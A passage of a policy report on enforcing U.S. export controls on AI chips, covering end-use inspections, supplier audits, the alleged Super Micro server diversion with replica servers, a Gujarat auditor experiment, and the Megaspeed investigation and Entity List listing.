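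In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked BIS for the results of every end-use check in Asia involving AI chips or servers, including any that the Commerce Department had canceled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026). His letter followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and the company denies wrongdoing.

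### What an inspector cannot see

A favorable inspection shows only where the servers were on the day of the visit. The operator can sell them the next day, and if the officer returns a year later, the servers may have been in Shenzhen for most of that time. More frequent visits shorten the gap, but even quarterly inspections would leave about three months in which diversion could go unnoticed.

The officer may also be shown the wrong machines. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, helped stage "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say Benlin Yuan,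 who has pleaded not guilty, helped organize sham inspections to mislead U.S. authorities about where the chips were going, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

Remote use is even harder to detect during a visit. A server running a model for a company in Beijing looks the same as one running a model for a bank in Kuala Lumpur. An officer would need the operator's customer contracts, billing records and perhaps network logs. Even then, a cloud customer may be renting for someone else. Suppliers now collect customer checks from data centers, which should help because BIS can ask for them. An officer could then compare a list of tenants with the machines on the floor, though a visit alone could not show whether the list was complete.

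### What partner governments can do

Unlike a visiting U.S. officer, local police can search an office, seize records or arrest someone. But they enforce their own country's law, which may not prohibit the shipment. Singapore's foreign minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the country was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Singapore does enforce controls that countries have agreed on together.

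On February 27, 2025, Singapore prosecutors used fraud law to charge three men over servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. Two of them were the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company. The two allegedly assured Dell and Super Micro in 2024 that the servers would stay with the authorized users, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. The investigation began with an anonymous tip. In 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, according to The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026). The servers were worth more than $390 million in total, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

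Prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of U.S. export law to win the fraud case, because the alleged crime is lying to a supplier. This helped them because Singapore did not know where the servers had ended up. Its law minister said in March 2025 that they might have stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere, and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In April, Singapore advised companies to take steps to comply with export controls on advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

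A Malaysian permit rule of July 2025 requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping U.S. AI chips onward. Smugglers can ignore the rule or lie on the form, but customs officers now have grounds under Malaysian law to stop the shipment.

On August 24, 2026, Taiwan's Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people over the alleged export to China of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the Associated Press. (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.) Prosecutors allege that 74 servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Some defendants allegedly created fake websites to make the buyers look genuine.

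Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four of the defendants, including an Nvidia manager who they say authorized the release of the chips. Nvidia said it would help Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of two of its former employees. The prosecutors also noted that sellers were supposed to send their own staff to visit anyone buying more than eight high-end AI servers.

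## Audits by chip and server makers

U.S. inspectors reach only a small share of the sites where AI servers are installed. Chip designers and server makers can inspect some of the others, and they have an advantage over the government because they know the serial number of every machine they shipped. In a supplier audit, the maker or a firm it hires inspects a customer's premises or records. The main weakness is that the company paying for the inspection profited from the sale and probably hopes for another. Prosecutors allege an extreme version of this problem at Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, where they say a cofounder and a manager helped a customer deceive the company's compliance staff.

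### Where the right to inspect comes from

A private company cannot enter a customer's building without permission, so it usually asks for that permission in the sales contract. The contract can let the seller visit the site, read the customer's resale records and suspend deliveries if the customer refuses. But it binds only the parties that signed it, so if a distributor resells the servers, the manufacturer can inspect the new owner's site only if the distributor's contract with that owner includes the same right.

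Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia makes its direct customers follow the export rules but has very little visibility after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. He conceded that some computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, "from our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him.

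BIS can create a stronger right to inspect by making audits or reports a condition of a license, and a customer that refuses them risks losing its supply. This was little help in Malaysia or Singapore before the November 2026 rule. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring periodic on-site audits or inventories of exported chips, according to Alvarez & Marsal.

Warranty and support requests can help a seller detect diversion without visiting the customer. A customer who reports a broken server normally gives its serial number and an address for the repair. If a server sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur needs a new part in Shenzhen, the manufacturer has a good reason to investigate. A customer running hundreds of servers should have some failures, so a lack of repair requests can also be evidence of diversion, though it is weak because the customer may do its own repairs.

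Customers may agree to inspections mainly because they want more chips. Nvidia can pressure even indirect customers by telling server makers not to supply them. In November 2026 it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

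### How an audit runs

Suppose a server maker audits a company in Malaysia. The company has bought 400 servers, each with eight H200s, and says that all of them are running in one data center.

Like a BIS officer, the auditor should choose a random sample of machines from the maker's own shipping records, because a list supplied by the customer might leave out servers it has sold. Ideally, the customer does not learn which machines were chosen until the visit begins.

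At the site, the auditor finds each machine in the sample and compares its serial number with the factory records. A label on the case is weak evidence because anyone can move or copy it. The management software on a running server also shows the serial numbers of the server and its chips, which are much harder to fake there. The auditor should therefore ask to watch the operator log in to the machine.

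Auditors can check electricity use against the number of servers a company says it is running. At about 10 kilowatts each, 400 busy servers draw roughly 4 megawatts. If the meter shows 600 kilowatts, most of the servers are idle, switched off or somewhere else. A low reading calls for an explanation but doesn't prove diversion, because idle servers use much less power than busy ones. Network records can also help, since a company that rents out hundreds of servers should have a fast internet connection and traffic from its customers. Electricity and network records also cover the months between auditors' visits.

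The auditor's report should list separately the servers the auditor saw running, those the auditor saw in boxes, and those the customer said were elsewhere. The compliance office then decides whether to keep selling, hold the next delivery until the customer produces more evidence, or stop. If the sales team makes or can reverse that decision, the audit may have little effect.

A manufacturer can also use serial numbers to trace a server that someone has found back to its original buyer. After Bloomberg reported that Nvidia hardware was in a Shanghai data center, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. This narrowed the search to that customer and any later buyers, but only after a news organization had found the servers.

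These checks make more work for honest customers. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said he supported the extra work if it got the products to the right people.

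### The charges in the Super Micro case

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three people, each accused of conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a cofounder, director and senior vice president of a U.S. server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the server maker, but Super Micro has acknowledged that it is the company involved.

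Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving banned hardware.

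Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the indictment. Prosecutors give a specific figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of U.S.-assembled servers went to Company-1 and then to China. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

The growth in the customer's purchases was a warning sign. It was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with purchases of $99.7 million, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment alleges that it took more than five times as much in a few weeks the following spring.

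Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the customer had enough data center space.

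In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say that thousands of non-working replicas stood in for real servers that had already gone to China, and that some of the replicas reappeared before the Commerce Department's inspection that December.

### What the audit could not detect

Counting boxes and reading labels can show an auditor that a customer has objects that look like servers, but not that they work or are the machines the customer bought. People inside Super Micro who knew what compliance staff wanted to see also allegedly worked against the company's auditors. The table compares the checks that allegedly failed with stronger versions.

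| Check | How it allegedly failed | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to have it lifted | Only the compliance office or the board can lift it |
| Choice of auditor | Chang arranged a "friendly" one | Sales staff do not choose the auditor or learn the name beforehand |
| Site visit | Chang and the customer's executives managed the auditors' access | An unannounced visit |
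| Server count | Replicas stood in for the real machines | The auditor has a random sample switched on |
| Proof of data center space | The leases were false | The auditor contacts the landlord directly and checks the electricity supply |

Switching machines on would probably have helped most, because a replica cannot start up and report its serial number. The auditor would have needed to test only a few. If half the boxes in a warehouse held replicas, a random sample of five would include at least one about 97 percent of the time. Testing a boxed server takes some work because it needs a suitable power supply, but the cost is small compared with a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

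Unannounced visits are useful when a customer needs time to prepare, and prosecutors describe such preparations before the December inspection. They would help less if the replicas stayed in the warehouse between visits. Customers may have good security reasons for turning away strangers, so a supplier would need to agree with them in advance on how its auditors identify themselves. If a customer still refuses entry, the supplier can at least hold the next delivery.

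Using inspectors unknown to the sales staff would make it harder to arrange for a friendly inspector. An honest inspector could still be fooled by a convincing fake, so the machines would also need to be tested.

The auditors could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. At $282,000 each, the price in the Earthmade indictment, $2.5 billion would buy almost 9,000 servers, or fewer if many contained newer and more expensive chips. Running them would take tens of megawatts. A buyer might store servers for a few months while it finishes a data center, but AI chips lose value quickly, so few companies would leave much of such a purchase in boxes without a firm installation date.

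Prosecutors say surveillance cameras at the site recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. An audit clause that gave the supplier access to security footage might have exposed the alleged staging, but the supplier would have needed to ask for the right hours from the right cameras.

As a cofounder, Liaw had the seniority to put pressure on compliance staff, and an ordinary employee might reasonably have believed him. This is a reason to give the power over holds and audits to people whom a sales executive cannot overrule, rather than to conclude that no audit would work against a cofounder.

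### Super Micro's response and the court cases

Super Micro initially put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to The Washington Times (2026). Chief executive Charles Liang later wrote that the defendants had deceived the company and broken its policies, and that it had cut ties with them. Liaw left the board, and the company appointed an acting chief compliance officer.

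Two independent directors led Super Micro's internal investigation, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. The company says the review found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*, but that finding does not cover people who have left. Super Micro has received a grand jury subpoena about the charges, its compliance program and its internal controls, so prosecutors may reach their own view of how the audits failed.

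Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and the court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that he pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, whose terms are not public. His plea is not proof against the other two. The Indian Express reports that the scheme alleged in the indictment began around October 2023.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that his trial was set for November 2, but Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, published later in November, still described the allegations as unproven in court. Chang was a fugitive at the time of Sun's plea. Super Micro is not a defendant.

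Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on November 13 that it was investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and that Super Micro had provided only limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to the authorities.

A shareholder class action filed on March 25, soon after the indictment, accuses Super Micro of misleading investors by not disclosing that many of its sales to Chinese companies broke export law and that its compliance program had serious weaknesses. *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in October another shareholder sued the directors and officers on the company's behalf, accusing them of enabling the scheme.

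*Supermicro sued by shareholders* (Morales, 2026) describes a further claim that a former chief growth officer, who is married to a departing Nvidia executive, must have known about the sales. Prosecutors have not charged her, and the phrase "must have known" suggests that the shareholders are inferring this from her position. If any of these suits reaches the exchange of documents, the shareholders could obtain the audit reports and the messages about lifting the holds, which would show what Super Micro's managers learned from the audits and when.

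### Outside auditors

Hiring an outside firm can keep sales staff out of an audit, but somebody still has to choose and pay the auditor.

H200 chips must pass an independent test, which Newsday describes as a third-party review, before they go to China. The laboratory can confirm that the chips match the license, which would catch an exporter trying to ship a more powerful model. It can't determine where the chips go after export. Unless BIS names the laboratory, the exporter can choose one and will normally pay for the test.

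Licensed buyers also have to meet security conditions and identify their end users. Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that advises companies on export compliance, recommends that data center operators commission an independent security assessment before they apply for a license. An operator can learn a lot from such an assessment, but it is weaker evidence for BIS because the operator picks the assessor and can withhold an unfavorable draft.

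BIS used a different arrangement in the Data Center Validated End User program, created in 2024 for foreign data centers seeking advance approval. Operators had to describe their security and customers, report to BIS and accept on-site reviews by U.S. officials. Operators could not choose a lenient reviewer, but the reviews needed government staff, who are in short supply.

In most supplier audits, the seller pays for the inspection of its customer, so the customer has no influence over the auditor's fee. The seller still does, and it may be unhappy with an auditor who reports that a $500 million customer has no servers.

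### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect do not choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

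The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

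Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of the factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers who measured the same kind of emissions for the researchers found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

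Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it does not show precisely how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses.

The result applies to AI chips in one important respect, because a firm that inspects data centers for a server maker, like the factories' auditors, may lose its next contract if it causes trouble. A central fund, paid for by a fee on exporters, could remove that pressure. Assigning auditors at random would have made it much harder to arrange a friendly one for Company-1.

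Repeat inspections would also make better use of BIS's officers. If Southeast Asia had 300 AI sites, for example, BIS would need 18 officers, each spending half their time on AI hardware, to visit every site quarterly. If private auditors made those 1,200 visits and BIS repeated a random fifth of them, it would need about four such officers. Auditors would not know which of their reports BIS would check.

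But the regulator in Gujarat had authority over every factory in the experiment, while BIS depends on foreign governments for access. Servers can also be moved, unlike a factory's chimney, which a second engineer can measure again soon after the first. If BIS finds servers missing two months after an audit, the auditor can say they were there during the audit. To check an audit, BIS would have to repeat the inspection within days or compare the auditor's list of serial numbers with later evidence.

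The experiment also dealt mainly with auditors who had reason to misreport their findings, not honest ones deceived by a customer. Better incentives might make an auditor look harder, but only a better test can distinguish a good replica from a real server. An exporter fund would therefore have to specify the tests as well as the fee.

### Nvidia's new compliance organization

Nvidia said in its May 2026 proxy statement, an annual document for shareholders, that it had no chief compliance officer. It did have compliance staff. Several executives managed the risks in their own areas, and a board committee oversaw trade compliance, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*.

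Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned this arrangement in a June 1 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had reviewed the company's customer checks and monitoring after the Super Micro indictment, and whether it had used external auditors. She also pointed out that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner.

Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls on November 17. It has three directors, meets at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams were to report to the committee and to Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive. Jensen Huang had resigned earlier that month after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation. He returned about a week after the announcement.

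On November 30, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer and said it was considering external candidates. The officer will oversee compliance across the company and report to Huang and the board. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of products and customers, and the chief security officer will report directly to Huang.

Nvidia originally planned for the compliance officer to report through a board committee, according to a Reuters account cited in Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". Adrian Balfour, chair of the advisory firm Envorso, considers it "perfectly normal" for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the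 board, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny*.

Balfour is right that the arrangement is common, but it matters more whether the officer can stop a sale over the chief executive's objection, and whether the board would hear about any attempt to reverse the decision. Super Micro's compliance staff could stop shipments too, but prosecutors say senior colleagues then worked to get them released. Nvidia could guard against this by requiring the new board committee to approve the release of any shipment the compliance officer had put on hold.

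Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still in permitted locations. It will also require neoclouds based outside the United States to use its tracking software. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. But Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers rather than to the data centers it visits, so it depends on the server makers for an accurate list of where the servers went. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, which would let his officials compare Nvidia's list with their own import records.

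## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought so much Nvidia hardware that U.S. officials, Nvidia's inspectors and police in two Asian countries looked into it. Its case shows what sales records, government inspections and supplier audits can reveal about one customer. No court or agency has found that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and by early December 2026 the Justice Department had announced no charges against it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

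Megaspeed separated from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg estimate, based on trade records, that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. It reportedly rented much of this to Alibaba. At the server price in the Earthmade indictment, $4.6 billion would buy about 16,000 servers, or fewer if many contained newer chips. Anyone trying to account for the purchases had to find that much hardware, most of it outside Singapore.

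### From the first suspicion to the no-sell list

The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement in mid-November 2026 that Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the departments did not identify the items involved or the rules that Megaspeed might have broken.

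News reports describe an earlier inspection that the departments' timeline omits. In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia because of doubts about the size of its purchases, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. The official found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, which raised suspicion that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. U.S. officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

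Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Crypto News Navigator, summarizing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement was due to take effect. Honest buyers had the same reason to buy before that date, so the timing proves little about Megaspeed's intentions. It does suggest that most of the chips had already been sold when investigators asked Nvidia for its records in May.

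The request covered both direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Some purchases might appear only in the files of server makers and distributors. Complete records could give investigators a list of serial numbers to look for, but not the machines' current location.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list of customers it refuses to supply. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. It has also sent Nvidia subpoenas over possible chip smuggling, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. A person familiar with the matter said Nvidia was cooperating and that investigators did not view it as a target.

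No-sell lists are private, and a reseller that screened Megaspeed's name against the government's lists before November 2026 would have found no match. The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request* cites trade data, reviewed by Reuters, showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. The dates suggest that some equipment may have kept arriving after Nvidia's decision, perhaps from companies that already had it in stock.

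### What the inspections could prove

At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang described what went wrong with Nvidia's own site visits. He said servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center installs them. Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", he said, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

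Published accounts of the hearing give no reason for Megaspeed's reluctance. The reason could have been innocent, such as not wanting a supplier to unpack expensive equipment before installation. But Nvidia could not rule out replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

| Inspection | Reported result | What it could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS visit in Malaysia, September 2024 | Equipment still in boxes | Megaspeed had hardware it was not yet using | Whether the boxes later left the site |
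| Nvidia's visits, up to June 2025 | Some boxes not open to inspection | A good reason to stop selling | Whether anything was missing |
| End-use check with Singaporean officers, June 2025 | Not published | What Megaspeed's managers and records said about the chips | Possibly the condition of sites in other countries |
| Indonesian police search, early 2026 | Unused racks and no AI chips | No chips at the place police searched | Whether chips had ever been there, or were at another site |

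The boxes in Malaysia could have been waiting to be installed or to be shipped elsewhere. If the BIS official recorded their serial numbers, a second visit a few months later could have shown whether the same machines were running, still boxed or gone.

Indonesian police acted at the FBI's request, according to a senior Indonesian official quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware probably went to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it continued to China, possibly by private jet. The search only weakly supports that claim. Megaspeed's listed address is in a Jakarta office building, and the company also rents space at a data center about 45 kilometers away. If police searched only the office, they would not have expected to find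 thousands of servers there.

The Malaysian and Indonesian accounts are hard to reconcile. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, though his trade ministry has opened an inquiry into whether Speedmatrix re-exported any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore is still trying to establish who ultimately used the chips. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore had asked the United States for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

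In its defense, Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed it over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. BIS has not published the result of its check. The Malaysian ministry did not immediately answer when The Business Times asked in November 2026 whether it had carried out the inspections Megaspeed described. Even an honest finding of "no evidence" might mean only that inspectors saw nothing wrong in the part of the hardware they were shown.

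In November 2026 Megaspeed hired a U.S. law firm to count all its AI chips and assess whether it had followed the export rules. Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it owned. A list of every serial number, checked against Nvidia's and the server makers' records, would be the best evidence it could offer. But outsiders would need to repeat some of the checks because Megaspeed is paying for the work.

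### The Shanghai data center and the rented chips

In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia Blackwell hardware listed in loan documents for a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang. One rack had served as collateral for a loan to Shanghai Shuoyao, which describes itself as a service provider to Megaspeed. Megaspeed had used images of the site in a 2024 investor presentation that did not list China as the location. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

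The dates also complicate any link to Megaspeed. Gigabyte traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that received it in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says Alice Huang had left at the end of August. Gigabyte did not name the customer, and has asked it for an explanation. The rack is strong evidence that someone broke the rules, but so far it is only circumstantial evidence of Megaspeed's involvement.

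Investigators might be able to build a case without finding that any chips are missing. Under BIS's November 2026 interpretation of its older rules, the sale of the chips could have been a violation if Alibaba rented more than half of a Megaspeed site's computing power, even if every server stayed in Malaysia. Neither department has said whether it is pursuing this theory.

### The Entity List rule

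BIS filed a rule on November 23, 2026 that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, about 17 months after the end-use check. The agency cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. The committee of officials from several departments that makes these decisions can act on a risk without proving a past violation.

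Exporters now need a license to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive. The companies include Speedmatrix and a firm listed under Malaysia as PT Megaspeed International. Malaysia's trade ministry says only two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary has almost the same name as the listed PT firm, so exporters screening a customer in Jakarta should not rely on the country heading alone.

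Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain why the listing took so long, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused it of delaying despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also publicly criticized Commerce, but President Trump later backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the department had added no names to the list since October 2025, and House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced its investigation.

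The delay mattered because the listing would have had much more effect in June 2025, when most AI servers bound for Singapore and Malaysia still needed no license. By the time BIS listed Megaspeed, its November 19 rule had already changed that.

One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. The listing may change little for advanced AI chips, because Apex already needed a license for them as a subsidiary of a Chinese company. But it also covers ordinary U.S. goods and could make other suppliers reluctant to deal with Apex.

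BIS left a designation known as Footnote 4 out of Megaspeed's listing. For companies with this designation, U.S. law covers a wider range of foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, noticed the omission. He argued that without the designation, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

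His argument overlooks the separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which already applies worldwide. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS appears to be right about the most powerful chips, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that Megaspeed may still be able to buy some weaker foreign-made chips and networking equipment. It is unclear whether BIS left out the footnote deliberately.

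None of this removes the servers Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry may have more influence over them, since it said it would advise data center operators not to provide space or services to any of the seven companies.

### What Nvidia's executives told Congress

Lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors on December 1 and Teter on December 2, and Huang testified publicly on December 3. Congressman Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, but that Teter had told lawmakers "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that nobody at Nvidia was in charge of it, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

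Huang also credited Teter with the no-sell decision. Both men could be telling the truth, because several executives shared the compliance work at the time. A general counsel could cut off a customer without being in charge of the checks that should have come earlier. If that is what happened, no one was clearly responsible for deciding whether the concerns U.S. officials raised in 2024 were serious enough to stop sales.

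Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Teter's answers contradicted Huang's "in a number of places". He also said Teter knew the answers to the committee's questions, whereas Huang had repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, said Teter had not given clear answers on export compliance. Since both interviews were private, the public has only the lawmakers' accounts of most of these contradictions.

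Huang had a conflict of interest throughout the decisions about Megaspeed. He testified that he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, which he did not report to Nvidia's board or the government. He said other staff managed the business relationship, and that he could not recall when he had learned of the no-sell decision or whether he had discussed it with her. Nvidia eventually stopped selling to her company, but the public evidence cannot show whether it would have stopped sooner without the relationship.

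In late summer 2025, after Singapore police had questioned Alice Huang and restricted her travel, Teter also called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the agency was involved. People who spoke to Bloomberg said it was not. Nvidia said that Teter did not know about the relationship when he made the call, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Because the call concerned police action against a customer's chief executive, it looks more like an attempt to learn about the investigation than the ordinary contact a company has with its regulator during a records request.

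At the public hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said she could not tell whether his answers reflected "willful blindness" or incompetence. Huang replied that Nvidia had complied with all U.S. export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates.

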